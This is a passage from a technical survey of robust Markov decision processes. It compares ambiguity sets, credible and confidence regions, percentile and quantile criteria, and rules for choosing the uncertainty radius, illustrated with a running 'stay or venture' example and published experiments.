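| Total variation, r above 1 − γ | SA / ((1 − γ)²rε²) | one tenth, for r = 0.1 |
| Chi-squared, r around 1 | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 100 times |

For total variation radii below 1 − γ, robust learning needs as many samples as learning in an ordinary MDP, and it never needs more at larger radii. With the chi-squared divergence, it can need many more. Shi and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for chi-squared match only when the radius is near 1. As the radius rises above 1, the lower bound falls until the radius reaches about 1/(1 − γ), then grows.

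The earlier calculation of small errors at every step suggests why total variation makes the task easier. If nature can send the planner to the trap with probability r at every step, the planner looks at most about 1/r steps ahead, and errors in the estimates have less time to build up. The saving in data therefore comes from planning over a shorter horizon, so it is of little use to a planner who cares about the distant future.

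The chi-squared divergence has the opposite effect because it magnifies errors in small probabilities. With a radius of 1, nature can raise the probability of a bad outcome from q to about q + √q. If the estimate is zero, the worst-case probability is also zero, but if the estimate is one in 10,000, the worst case is about 1%. Telling these two cases apart takes a lot of data. Under total variation, an error of one in 10,000 changes the worst-case probability by only one in 10,000.

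### Distributions over models

All the sets so far draw a sharp line between models that count fully and models that don't count at all. Xu and Mannor (2012) softened it in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Their planner gives several ambiguity sets, each inside the next, with a confidence level for each. Nature then picks a probability distribution over models and must respect all of these levels. (Many papers use "distributionally robust" more loosely, for any problem where nature picks the next-state distribution.)

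Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, write the condition for each state s as

$$\mu_s(O_s^i) \ge \alpha_s^i \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n, \qquad O_s^1 \subseteq O_s^2 \subseteq \dots \subseteq O_s^n$$

Here $\mu_s$ is nature's distribution over the parameters in that state, and the $O_s^i$ are the nested sets. The largest has a confidence level of 1.

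In stay or venture, suppose the planner is 50% confident that the chance of falling is at most 2%, 90% confident that it is at most 4%, and certain that it is at most 20%. The worst case consistent with these beliefs puts 50% of the weight on 2%, 40% on 4% and 10% on 20%, which gives an average chance of 4.6%. Venturing is then worth 21.3, so the planner ventures. An ordinary robust planner who guards against every chance up to 20% would stay.

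The calculation uses the average because Xu and Mannor proved that only the mean parameters affect the expected return. The problem therefore reduces to an ordinary robust MDP whose ambiguity set contains all the means that nature can produce. The proof requires the parameters in different states to be independent, and it treats each visit to a state as a visit to a new state, so nature draws the chance of falling again each time. If nature drew it once and kept it, the same weights would make venturing worth 24.4, and the reduction would be somewhat too cautious.

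This approach can also give an unseen trap limited weight. A planner might be 95% confident that the trap is impossible and otherwise allow a probability of up to 20%, which amounts to planning for a probability of 1%. This result depends on the 95%, which the planner cannot derive solely from a record without falls.

Nested sets suit beliefs with a single peak, but they fit poorly if, for example, a machine is either sound or defective and nothing in between is likely. Yu and Xu therefore allow sets that don't overlap, along with limits on means and variances. In their simulations of machine replacement and path planning, the resulting policies did better than the nominal, robust and nested-set policies. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) extended the approach to Wasserstein sets and mixtures of distributions. A planner can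 then define one set using both a limit on distance from the data and other knowledge, such as a known mean.

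## Sets built to contain the true model

The most common rule for choosing the radius is to make the ambiguity set large enough to contain the true model with a chosen probability, usually 95%. With at least that probability, the policy's true return is then no lower than the robust value. The set shrinks as data accumulate, so the planner becomes less cautious without manual adjustment.

### A radius from the number of observations

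For L1 sets, Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard radius for each row of the transition model:

$$\psi(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n(s,a)}\,\log\frac{S\,A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

Here n(s,a) is the number of recorded moves from state s under action a, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and 1 − δ is the coverage. The formula comes from three steps:

1. Take any group of next states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency of landing in the group exceeds its true probability by ψ/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nψ²/2).
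2. The L1 distance between two rows is twice the largest difference in probability over any group of states. The estimate is therefore within ψ of the truth unless some group is off by more than ψ/2. There are 2^S groups, and the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, which gives the factor 2^S. Statisticians call this sum the union bound.
3. All SA rows must be right at once. A second union bound allows each row to fail with probability δ/(SA). The earlier example with 25 states used the same correction when it allowed each bound to fail only 0.2% of the time.

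With 100 states, two actions and 95% coverage, the logarithm is 77.6. The groups of states contribute 69.3 of this, the number of rows 5.3, and the confidence level only 3.0, so raising the coverage to 99% would require just 2% more data. A radius of 0.1 requires about 15,500 observations of every row. With fewer than 39, the radius is above 2, the largest possible L1 distance, so the set contains every possible row and the data have no effect on the plan. The observations needed per row grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. The number of rows also grows, so the total number of observations grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

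The rule requires a lot of data even in stay or venture, where S and A are both 2. If the estimated chance of falling is 1%, the planner ventures only when every chance of falling in the set is below 1/19, or 5.26%, which allows an error of less than 4.26 percentage points. The L1 radius counts the change in both probabilities, so it must be below 0.085, which takes about 1,590 recorded ventures.

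An exact calculation needs far fewer. If the record shows one fall in 100 ventures, the planner can look for the value of p at which so few falls would occur only 5% of the time. That value is 4.7%, which is already below the threshold. The difference between 1,590 and 100 has several causes, which the table removes one after another:

| Calculation | Ventures needed |
|---|---|
| The formula above | 1,590 |
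| Leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, which can't be wrong | 1,400 |
| Correcting for one uncertain row instead of four | 1,015 |
| Guarding only against a p that is too low | 820 |
| Exact binomial probabilities | 100, with one fall |

Most of the unnecessary caution comes from Hoeffding's inequality, because it holds for every true probability, including 50%, where observed frequencies vary most. At p = 1/19, the variance is only a fifth as large. The union bound over rows adds little caution here by comparison. An exact calculation that corrects for all four rows lets the planner venture after one fall in 119 ventures.

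Petrik and Russel suggest replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which accounts for the variance. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues tried this in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2021) and found little difference in their experiments.

Knowing in advance how the states rank by value helps more. In some inventory problems, for example, having more stock is never worse. The worst case then only moves probability down the ranking, so the bound has to cover S groups of states instead of 2^S. With 100 states, the logarithm drops from 77.6 to 12.9, which cuts the data requirement by a factor of six. But planners seldom know the full ranking, and Petrik and Russel use this version mainly to show how much any improvement to the bound could achieve. They also shrink the Hoeffding sets by treating transitions that never appear in the data as impossible, which brings back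 the problem of the unseen trap.

### Credible regions

A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over transition models that expresses its beliefs before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior. A credible region is a set that contains the true row with a chosen posterior probability.

Petrik and Russel build such a set by sampling. For each state and action, they draw 1,000 rows of transition probabilities from the posterior and use their average as the nominal row. The radius is the L1 distance from the nominal row that only a share δ/(SA) of the samples exceed, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and 1 − δ is the desired coverage. With 50 states, five actions and 95% coverage, this share is 0.02%, which is too small to estimate from 1,000 samples.

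The 95% means something different in each approach. A confidence region, such as the Hoeffding set, contains the true model for at least 95% of the datasets that model could generate. A credible region contains the true model with 95% probability given the observed data, and that probability depends on the prior.

Suppose the planner's prior in stay or venture treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After one fall in 100 ventures, the posterior probability that p is above 1/19 is 2.8%. A 95% credible region for this row reaches to 4.6%, which is below 1/19, so the planner ventures.

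### The percentile criterion

Coverage is a property of the set, but what the planner wants is a policy with a good return that can be relied on. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, make that the objective. Their percentile criterion is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{y}\;\Big\{\,y \;:\; \Pr\big[R(\pi,P)\ge y\big]\ge 1-\delta\,\Big\}$$

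where P is a random model from the posterior. For δ = 5%, the planner looks for the policy whose return is at least y in 95% of plausible models, with y as high as possible. Setting δ to zero gives the worst case, and setting it to 50% gives the median. In an earlier paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, Delage and Mannor describe the criterion as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism.

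With the same prior and one fall in 100 ventures, venturing has a return of at least 21.3 with 95% probability. Staying is worth 20, so the planner ventures.

Delage and Mannor studied when to repair a machine that deteriorates over time if the planner doesn't know the probabilities of deterioration exactly. The problem has since become a benchmark. For instance, *Policy Based Branch and Bound* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) uses it to test an algorithm for planning with several candidate models.

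Optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, so planners solve a robust MDP instead. If the ambiguity set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, the robust value is a lower bound on the best achievable percentile, though the bound may be loose.

Behzadian and colleagues show that the guarantee falls short of the best percentile by at most the largest span of any row's set multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95. The span of a set is the largest difference in expected next value between any two rows in it, counting the reward for the move as part of the value. The bound therefore depends on how wide the set is in the direction that affects value, and a set can be very wide in other directions without loosening the bound.

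### Why the set need not contain the true model

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where a credible region is much too wide in the direction that matters. A single action has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), which a planner would reach from a uniform prior after seeing each good outcome nine times and the bad one never. The mean probabilities are 48%, 48% and 5%. The planner wants a guarantee that holds with 80% probability.

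The L1 credible region has a radius of 0.277, so the worst case moves about 14% of the probability to the bad outcome. That outcome then has a probability of about 18%, and the guaranteed return falls to 0.025. Lobo and colleagues put the true 20th percentile of the return at 0.17, while an exact calculation gives 0.153, about six times the guarantee. Under the posterior, there is only a 1.9% chance that the bad outcome's probability exceeds 18%, so the guarantee holds with about 98% confidence when the planner asked for 80%.

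Most of the uncertainty in this posterior is about how probability is split between the two good outcomes. Both give the same reward, so the split doesn't affect the return. The credible region must still be wide enough to cover this uncertainty, and the worst-case model in the wider region gives the bad outcome a higher probability.

Petrik and Russel argue that coverage is a stronger requirement than a safe guarantee needs:

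1. Let v̂ be the robust values of the chosen policy. The guarantee is safe if, in every state, the worst-case expectation of v̂ at the next step is no higher than its true expectation.
2. If the set contains the true row, the worst case over the set can't be higher than the expectation under that row. Coverage is therefore sufficient.
3. Coverage ensures this for every possible table of values at once, and so for every policy.
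4. The planner carries out only one policy, which has only one table of robust values.
5. It is therefore enough that, for each row, the inequality holds for v̂ with probability 1 − δ/(SA). The set doesn't have to contain the true row.

To see why the first premise holds, let g be the largest amount by which v̂ exceeds the policy's true value in any state. The worst-case expectation of v̂ over next states is no higher than its expectation under the true model, so v̂ can exceed the true value in one state only if it also does so in a possible next state. Discounting reduces that excess to at most γg. Hence g ≤ γg, and since γ < 1, g cannot be positive.

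The step from the fourth premise to the fifth relies on the Bayesian view. There, once the data are fixed, v̂ is a fixed table of numbers and only the true row is uncertain. In the frequentist view, both v̂ and the set change with the data, and records that make the set misleading may also produce a v̂ for which that error matters, so the weaker condition would need a separate proof.

A guarantee for v̂ alone is also less practical, because it covers only the policy that the planner computed, and any other policy needs a new calculation. A confidence region gives valid guarantees for all policies, including one that a manager adjusts by hand afterwards or the one an organisation already uses.

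### Fitting the set to the values

The weaker condition is circular, because the set depends on v̂ and v̂ depends on the set. Petrik and Russel's algorithm, called RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), gets round this by keeping a growing list of value tables:

1. Start the list with one table, such as the values of the optimal policy under the nominal model.
2. For each row and each table on the list, use posterior samples to find the level that the true expected next value exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
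3. For each row, find the smallest L1 ball that includes, for every table on the list, some row whose expected next value is at or below that level. The centre of the ball may be anywhere.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls as its ambiguity set.
5. If the sets are also safe for the new robust values, stop. Otherwise, add those values to the list and return to step 2.

When the list has only one table, a ball of radius zero is enough, so the set for each row contains a single, suitably pessimistic row. The algorithm might never stop on its own, but a planner can end it at any point by using credible regions for the rows that still fail the test.

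Petrik and Russel first tested one step of the algorithm on an action that leads to five states worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets. With a target of 95%, the guarantees from the Hoeffding sets and the credible regions never exceeded the true return, so both were too cautious. The RSVF guarantee was too high about 5% of the time, which matched the target. The nominal model came closest to the true return but gave no meaningful protection.

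The algorithm was still too cautious in problems with many steps. One was RiverSwim, a standard test where an agent tries to swim up a river. With an uninformative prior, credible regions improved only slightly on Hoeffding sets, while RSVF improved a good deal on both. Russel and Petrik (2018) report in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* that, when the task was to control an invasive species, RSVF's guarantees were tighter than those from credible regions by almost a factor of two. None of the robust methods gave too high a guarantee in either problem. Russel and Petrik attribute the remaining caution to the union bound across states, the approximate construction of the sets, and rectangularity.

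These experiments measured the gap between the guarantee and the best achievable return. A smaller gap could mean a better policy or just a tighter guarantee for the same policy, so the results don't show how much the policies improved.

Behzadian and colleagues keep coverage but change the shape of the set by using a weighted L1 distance. Their method first solves the nominal model, then gives higher weights to next states whose values are far from the median, so raising the probability of a very bad state uses up more of the radius. Changing the weights also changes the coverage, so the last step is to recompute the radius.

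In the Dirichlet example, they give the bad outcome four times the weight of each good one. The set has about the same volume as before, but half the span, and the guarantee rises from −0.06 to 0.16 in their version of the calculation. (Since the exact percentile is 0.153, the second figure must include a small sampling or rounding error.)

They also tested the method on Delage and Mannor's machine problem, with ten states and two repair actions. The table gives the gap between the best return under the nominal model and the 95% guarantee, as a percentage of the size of that return:

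| Set | Credible region | Confidence region |
|---|---|---|
| L1, equal weights | 156% | 583% |
| L1, fitted weights | 41% | 105% |
| Limit on the largest change, equal weights | 156% | 345% |
| Limit on the largest change, fitted weights | 39% | 94% |

Fitting the weights makes the credible region's guarantee useful. The confidence region's guarantee improves even more, but it still falls short of the nominal return by about 100%. Across five problems, fitted weights reduced this gap by an average factor of 2.8 for credible regions and 1.6 for confidence regions. In a stock-keeping problem, however, the gap for L1 credible regions fell only from 97% to 90%.

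For confidence regions, the proof also requires the planner to choose the weights using different data from the data that determine the radius. Otherwise the shape of the set could depend on the same chance errors it has to guard against.

### Planning with quantiles

Lobo and colleagues do without an explicit set. They build the percentile into the Bellman equation, using the value at risk, a measure from finance. The value at risk of an uncertain quantity at level α, written VaR with a subscript α, is the highest level that the quantity reaches with probability at least 1 − α. Their operator is

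$$(Tv)(s) = \max_a\; \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\Big[\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde P$ is a random model from the posterior. For each state and action, the planner computes the expected one-step result under every sampled model and takes the α-quantile of these results. The state then gets the highest quantile among its actions, and the planner repeats the process until the values settle. The operator is a contraction, so they always do.

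If α = δ/S, the resulting value is at or below the policy's true value in every state with probability at least 1 − δ. The planner divides by the number of states, not the number of state-action pairs, because a deterministic policy uses only one row per state. In stay or venture, only one row is uncertain, so no division is necessary. The operator then gives venturing a value of 21.3, the same as the percentile criterion gives.

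This is still a robust MDP, but its ambiguity set depends on the values. For each row, the set contains every probability distribution whose expected result is at least the quantile, and the worst of these has an expected result equal to the quantile.

With plenty of data, the posterior for each row is close to a normal distribution, and the sets for all possible value tables then fit together into one ellipsoid. Lobo and colleagues compare its radius with that of a credible region at the same level. In at least one direction, the credible region is larger by a factor of at least

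$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}$$

The numerator is the radius, in standard deviations, of the ball around the centre that contains a share 1 − α of a normal distribution in S − 1 dimensions. The denominator is the corresponding one-sided distance for a normal distribution in one dimension.

| States | Factor at α = 5% | Factor at α = 5% divided by the number of states |
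|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 8.8 |

One sentence in the paper inverts the ratio, but the proof shows that the direction given here is correct. In S − 1 dimensions, an ellipsoid enlarged by less than this factor is too small to contain a share 1 − α of the posterior. The credible region does contain that share, so it cannot fit inside the ellipsoid.

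For 100 states at α = 5%, the smaller ellipsoid extends 1.64 standard deviations from the centre, while a credible region must extend 11.1. The probability that the ellipsoid contains the true row is below 10⁻⁵⁰. Yet for any one value table fixed in advance, the ellipsoid's worst case is still safe with 95% probability. Guarantees don't necessarily improve by the same factor of 6.7, because the direction in which the credible region extends furthest may have little effect on value. Behzadian and colleagues' weights keep the region narrow in the direction that does affect value.

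*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, discussed in the previous section, reaches a similar conclusion for one-off decisions. Its reverse KL sets can give valid bounds even when they have almost no chance of containing the true distribution. With 100 possible next states and n observations, 95% coverage requires a reverse KL radius of about 123/(2n), while a safe bound for one fixed value table requires only 2.7/(2n). The first radius is about 45 times the second, but the set is only about 6.7 times as wide, because KL divergence grows with the square of the distance for small changes.

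Lobo and colleagues compared policies by their 5th percentile return on a separate collection of models from the posterior. This is a better test than the tightness of a guarantee, because it measures what the policies achieve:

| Method | RiverSwim | Stock-keeping | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile operator | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| L1 credible region | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| L1 credible region, fitted weights | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
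| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

The operator did clearly better than the credible regions in pest control. In stock-keeping, fitting the weights of the credible region did nearly as well as the operator, and in RiverSwim the differences were within the margin of error. The Hoeffding planner probably scored zero in stock-keeping because it was too cautious to buy anything, and a shop that never buys stock earns and loses nothing.

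The advantage shrank at lower confidence levels. At 70% confidence, a soft-robust method, which gives weight to the average return, had a better 30th percentile in RiverSwim and pest control than the operator designed for that percentile. The operator optimises only a lower bound on the percentile, and it adds up separate bad cases across states, as happens with any rectangular set. Lobo and colleagues call this its main limitation and doubt that a tractable quantile operator could account for correlations between rows.

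### What coverage leaves open

All of these methods require a confidence level, which can't be determined from the data. After one fall in 100 ventures, the Bayesian planner ventures at any level below 97.2% and stays at any level above it, so a planner using the conventional 95% ventures while one using 99% stays. The nested sets in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* avoid relying on a single level, but the planner then has to justify several. A percentile also doesn't measure how bad the excluded models are, so the 95% guarantee would stay the same if the worst 5% of models became ten times worse.

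The Bayesian methods also depend on the prior, and even one that looks neutral can have a large effect. The uniform Dirichlet prior acts like one imaginary observation of every next state. Suppose there are 100 states and all 100 recorded transitions from one of them led to the same state. The posterior mean probability of that transition is only 101/200, or about 50%, and the rest is spread over transitions that were never observed. Behzadian and colleagues reduce this problem in RiverSwim by spreading the prior only over states that the agent can reach.

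Experiments rarely show the damage from a bad prior. Petrik and Russel drew the true model from the prior in their one-step tests, and Lobo and colleagues drew their test models from the same posterior as their training models. In both cases, the distribution used for planning was correct by construction.

Finally, the coverage guarantee assumes that the recorded moves are independent draws from the row that the planner will face. Suppose the chance of falling is 1% in summer and 10% in winter, and all the data come from summer. After 1,000 ventures with ten falls, the Hoeffding set includes chances of falling up to 6.4%, so the planner stays. After 10,000 ventures with 100 falls, the set has narrowed around the summer rate and reaches only 2.7%, so the planner ventures. If it is always winter from then on, venturing returns 13.8, while staying returns 20.

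The same problem arises when the states are too coarse or the data come from a simulator. For their cart-pole test, Behzadian and colleagues fitted a linear model to 100 recorded episodes, generated synthetic moves from it and grouped similar states into 200 cells. A 95% set built from those moves accounts for the error from having too few of them, but not for the differences between the linear model and a real cart and pole. Generating more moves would shrink the set without correcting the linear model's errors.

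## Other rules for choosing the radius

A planner who does not want to justify a 95% confidence level can derive the radius from another criterion. The table lists the main alternatives. Most of the theory concerns one-stage decisions, in which the planner chooses once and then sees the outcome.

| Rule | What the planner chooses | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall rate | how fast broken guarantees must become rarer as data accumulate | one-stage decisions, and MDPs without traps |
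| Out-of-sample performance | how much average return to trade for less variance | one-stage decisions with smooth, concave rewards |
| Detection error | how hard it must be to tell the worst-case model from the nominal one | sequential models, but only the errors of the test |
| Satisficing | the lowest acceptable return | any problem, for models within the tolerated error |
| Learned sets | how often held-out data may fall outside the set | one-stage decisions |

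### The rate of broken guarantees

A guarantee fails when the true return is below the robust value. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2021) required the probability of failure to shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\rho T}$, where T is the number of observations and the planner chooses ρ. They found that, for one-stage decisions with independent data, robust optimisation over a KL set of radius ρ gives the highest guarantees of any method that meets this requirement.

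Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to MDPs in which the return is the long-run average reward per step. The data can come from a single run of one policy, and the planner doesn't need to know which policy it was. Their ambiguity set contains every transition model P with

$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{n(s,a)}{T}\; D\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big) \;\le\; \rho$$

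where $\hat P$ is again the nominal model and n(s,a) the number of recorded moves. This is the reverse KL divergence, which allows for unseen transitions. All rows share one radius, and an error in a rarely visited row uses up little of it.

The proof that no other method can guarantee more is short:

1. Suppose another method guarantees more than the robust value for some record.
2. The set around that record then contains a model under which the policy earns less than the guarantee. By continuity, there is also such a model at a distance strictly below ρ.
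3. If that model is the true one, the probability of a record like this one shrinks at a rate equal to the distance, which is slower than ρ.
4. Every such record leads to a shortfall, so the other method breaks the requirement.

The earlier example of a route through 25 states shows the benefit. For normal errors, the corresponding set is a ball. Setting $e^{-\rho T}$ to 5% gives the ball a radius of 2.4 and a worst total error of −12. This is closer to the true 5% quantile of −8 than the −31 given by a ball large enough to contain all the errors with 95% probability.

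However, the theorem compares guarantees, so it doesn't show that the chosen policy earns more than a policy from another method. It also treats ρ as fixed, which leads to odd behaviour as data accumulate. Suppose a planner in stay or venture has independent records of ventures, 1% of which ended in a fall. The divergence between 1% and the threshold of 1/19 is 0.027, so with ρ = 0.03 the planner stays, and would still stay after a million ventures at the same rate. The extra data only make the guarantee more reliable. The permitted shortfall probability drops from 5% after 100 ventures to about one in ten trillion after 1,000, which is far more reliability than most planners need.

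The obvious fix is to let ρ shrink as T grows. Li and colleagues use ρ = 4.5/T in one experiment, which keeps the shortfall probability near 1%. With this rule, the planner in the stay-or-venture example would choose to venture once the data included 167 ventures. But the optimality theorem no longer applies, because the shortfall probability doesn't shrink exponentially as T grows. Bennouna and Van Parys found in 2021 that, for one-stage decisions, the best method depends on how quickly shortfalls must become rarer. KL sets are best if the required rate is exponential. For slower rates, the best method is to subtract a variance penalty from the nominal estimate, and for faster ones, to plan for the worst possible outcome.

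Li and colleagues also prove a bound for finite T, but it contains a term that grows with the square of the number of state-action pairs. With ten states, two actions and ρ = 0.01, the bound is uninformative until the record is more than half a million steps long. Their theory requires that the process can reach any state from any other, which excludes traps. Because the rows share a radius, the set is not rectangular and finding the worst model is NP-hard. They search for it with a randomised gradient method whose running time can grow exponentially with the numbers of states and actions. The search for the best policy relies on a convergence proof that doesn't assume a unique worst model, so the counterexample by Kitamura and colleagues may affect it.

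In their first experiment, they estimated the return of a fixed policy on a grid of 25 squares, using data from a different policy. The new method gave higher guarantees than two competitors for the same frequency of shortfalls, but these frequencies are rough because each setting had only 20 runs. The second experiment compared policies for a machine replacement problem with ten states. Over 100 runs, the new method's policy was best most often when the record had up to about 400 steps. With longer records, the ordinary policy for the nominal model was best most often. A robust policy based on a rectangular KL set did about as well as the new method on short records, so this test gives little reason to accept the harder computation.

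### Performance on new data

In machine learning, the usual way to set a parameter like the radius is cross-validation. The planner divides the data into parts, plans on all but one using several radii, tests each plan on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. It then chooses the radius with the best average result.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, argue that the average is the wrong thing to look at. They study a version of robust planning in which nature pays a penalty for moving away from the data, and a parameter δ sets how cheap such moves are. With a KL penalty and a small δ, the planner approximately maximises

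$$\text{mean reward} \;-\; \frac{\delta}{2}\,\times\,\text{variance of the reward}$$

The mean is highest at δ = 0, and its curve is flat there. A small increase in δ from zero therefore lowers the mean in proportion to δ², while the variance falls in proportion to δ. This is why a little robustness reduces the variance much more than it lowers the mean.

They demonstrate this on two problems with real data. The first is a portfolio problem with ten assets and only 50 months of returns. At δ = 3, the variance of the investor's utility fell by 42% and its mean by 0.07%. A planner who looked only at the mean would have chosen δ = 0, which means no robustness. The second is a classifier for breast cancer data, where δ = 0.2 improved the mean by 1.1% and cut the variance by 33%. At δ = 0.4, the mean was about the same as without robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower.

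To choose δ, Gotoh and colleagues draw a frontier of mean against variance using the bootstrap, which creates imitation datasets from the real one:

1. Draw n observations at random from the n real ones, with replacement.
2. Compute the robust decision from this new dataset for each value of δ.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the reward from each decision under the original data.
4. Repeat many times and combine the results for each δ.

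The planner then picks a point on the frontier. For the portfolio, the paper treats values of δ between 2 and 5 as reasonable, because beyond that range the variance falls more slowly and the mean falls faster. The usual confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% all gave points at the conservative end of the frontier. In a simulated stock-keeping problem, the bootstrap frontier had roughly the right shape with 50 observations but was less accurate with 10.

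Many managers would probably find this trade-off easier to discuss than a confidence level, but the theory requires a smooth, concave reward and a decision that can change in small steps. The choice between staying and venturing meets neither condition, since the maximin planner jumps from venturing to staying.

Another weakness of the bootstrap is that every decision is scored on the original data. Suppose the record shows one fall in 100 ventures. With a radius of zero, planners working from the imitation datasets almost always venture and average 33.6. The average falls to 32.5 with a radius of 3 percentage points and to 25.0 with 5 points. Caution can only lower the average in this test, because venturing is the best policy at the recorded rate of 1%. If the record contains no falls, the imitation datasets won't contain any either.

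Looking at the variance doesn't fully solve this problem, because much of the variance comes from ordinary luck. Even if p is known to be 1%, the return from venturing has a standard deviation of 9.7, because the time of the fall is random. The maximin rule doesn't account for that risk, whereas a planner who chooses the radius from a mean-variance frontier gives up expected return partly to avoid it.

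Both methods also assume that the held-out data resemble the situation the planner will face. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* (Kannan, Bayraksan and Luedtke, 2020) considers decisions that depend on a context, such as how much of a product to stock given last month's sales. The planner then has few or no past observations from exactly the current context, and the standard methods may not select the best radius. The paper proposes three alternatives, which worked better in its experiments.

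This is even harder in sequential problems, because a new policy takes the system to different states and the held-out record doesn't show what the policy would have earned there. The planner can reweight the recorded rewards to match the new policy, but Li and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates grows rapidly with the length of the record. Evaluating the policy with an estimated model instead brings back the errors that the radius was meant to guard against.

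### Models that a test could barely tell apart

The economists Anderson, Hansen and Sargent proposed in 2003 that a worst-case model deserves attention only if the available data could not easily rule it out. The planner chooses a detection error probability, and Hansen and Sargent have suggested values of around 10% or 20%. The radius then follows by trial and error:

1. Pick a radius, solve the robust problem and find the worst-case model.
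2. Simulate many records from the nominal model and many from the worst-case model, each as long as the real record.
3. For each record, guess that it came from whichever model makes it more likely.
4. Average the error rates for the two kinds of record. If the average is above the chosen value, increase the radius, and if it is below, reduce it.

An average error of 50% means the test does no better than a coin toss, and 0% means it always identifies the right model. Solving the robust Bellman equation already produces a worst-case model, so a planner with a rectangular set can run this test with little extra work.

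Suppose that in stay or venture the nominal p is 1% and the planner has a record of 100 ventures. To test this p against 1/19, the planner should guess 1/19 if the record shows three or more falls. This rule is wrong 7.9% of the time when p is 1% and 9.8% of the time when p is 1/19, an average of 8.9%. A planner who chooses a detection error of 10% therefore guards against values of p up to just under 5%, and ventures. With a detection error of 5%, the planner guards against values up to nearly 7%, and stays.

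The test is good at exposing worst cases in which every estimate is wrong at once. In the 25-state example, separate 5% bounds allowed every reward estimate to be 1.645 standard deviations too high at the same time. A test between that model and the nominal one would pick the wrong model only about once in 50,000 times. For a detection error of 10%, the planner must shrink each bound to 0.51 standard deviations, which changes the worst total error from −41 to −13. The set is still rectangular, so the planner can still use the fast algorithms.

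Anderson, Hansen and Sargent developed the rule for sequential economic models and derived bounds on the detection errors, but these bounds don't guarantee a return. If the nominal model has the wrong form, the true model may be one that the test would easily have told apart from it. The test also counts two models equally if they are equally hard to detect, even if the planner would lose far more under one than the other. Hansen and Sargent measure distance by the forward KL divergence, so a trap with a nominal probability of zero stays outside the set at any detection error.

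### Fixing the return and maximising the tolerated error

In robust satisficing, the planner states an acceptable return and looks for the policy that achieves it over the largest possible radius. Gotoh and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of the coverage approach, where the planner fixes the confidence level and then maximises the worst-case return.

A target is often easier to justify than a radius, because it can come from outside the model. A firm may need a certain income to repay a loan, for example. In stay or venture with an estimate of 1%, the targets work out as follows:

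| Target return | Venturing meets it up to p = | Staying meets it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.75% | never | venture |
| 25 | 3.2% | never | venture |
| 21 | 4.8% | never | venture |
| 20 | 5.3% | always | stay |
| 15 | 8.8% | always | stay |

The choice depends only on whether the target is above 20. If the target is 18, the planner stays even after a million ventures with a single fall, and earns 20 instead of almost 40, because only staying meets the target however large the error. A high target can make the planner not cautious enough. With a target of 25 and an estimate of 3%, it ventures even though an error of just 0.2 percentage points would put the target out of reach. It therefore helps to report the tolerated error with the policy, so that someone can judge whether it is large enough.

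Existing theory is enough to apply this rule to an MDP. The best robust value never rises as the radius grows, so the planner can use bisection to find the largest radius at which that value still meets the target, solving one robust MDP at each step. The resulting policy is guaranteed to meet the target for every model within that radius, but the method does not show that the true model is among them.

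The best-known version of this idea is info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions under severe uncertainty. Engineers have used it for structures with unknown loads, and conservation biologists for managing endangered species. The first of two objections from Moshe Sniedovich, its most persistent critic, is that info-gap is an instance of maximin. Ben-Haim insists that it is not a worst-case analysis. He argues that under severe uncertainty the worst case may be unlimited, so it makes more sense to find out how large an error a decision can survive. Sniedovich appears to be right about the mathematics, since finding the largest safe radius means checking the worst model at each radius, but that is not a reason to reject Ben-Haim's question.

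The second, more serious objection is that the tolerated error is measured from the estimate, which may be badly wrong under severe uncertainty. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the estimate is 10. Plan A is acceptable from 0 to 20. Plan B is acceptable everywhere except between 15 and 20. Info-gap ranks plan A above plan B because plan A tolerates an error of 10 in either direction and plan B tolerates only 5. But plan A fails over 80% of the range and plan B over 5%. If the estimate is little better than a guess, plan B is surely the better choice. Defenders answer that the estimate is still the best one available, and that it is useful to know how wrong it can be. This is a good argument when small errors are more likely than large ones, which is also when any set centred on a nominal model makes sense.

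### Learning the set from held-out data

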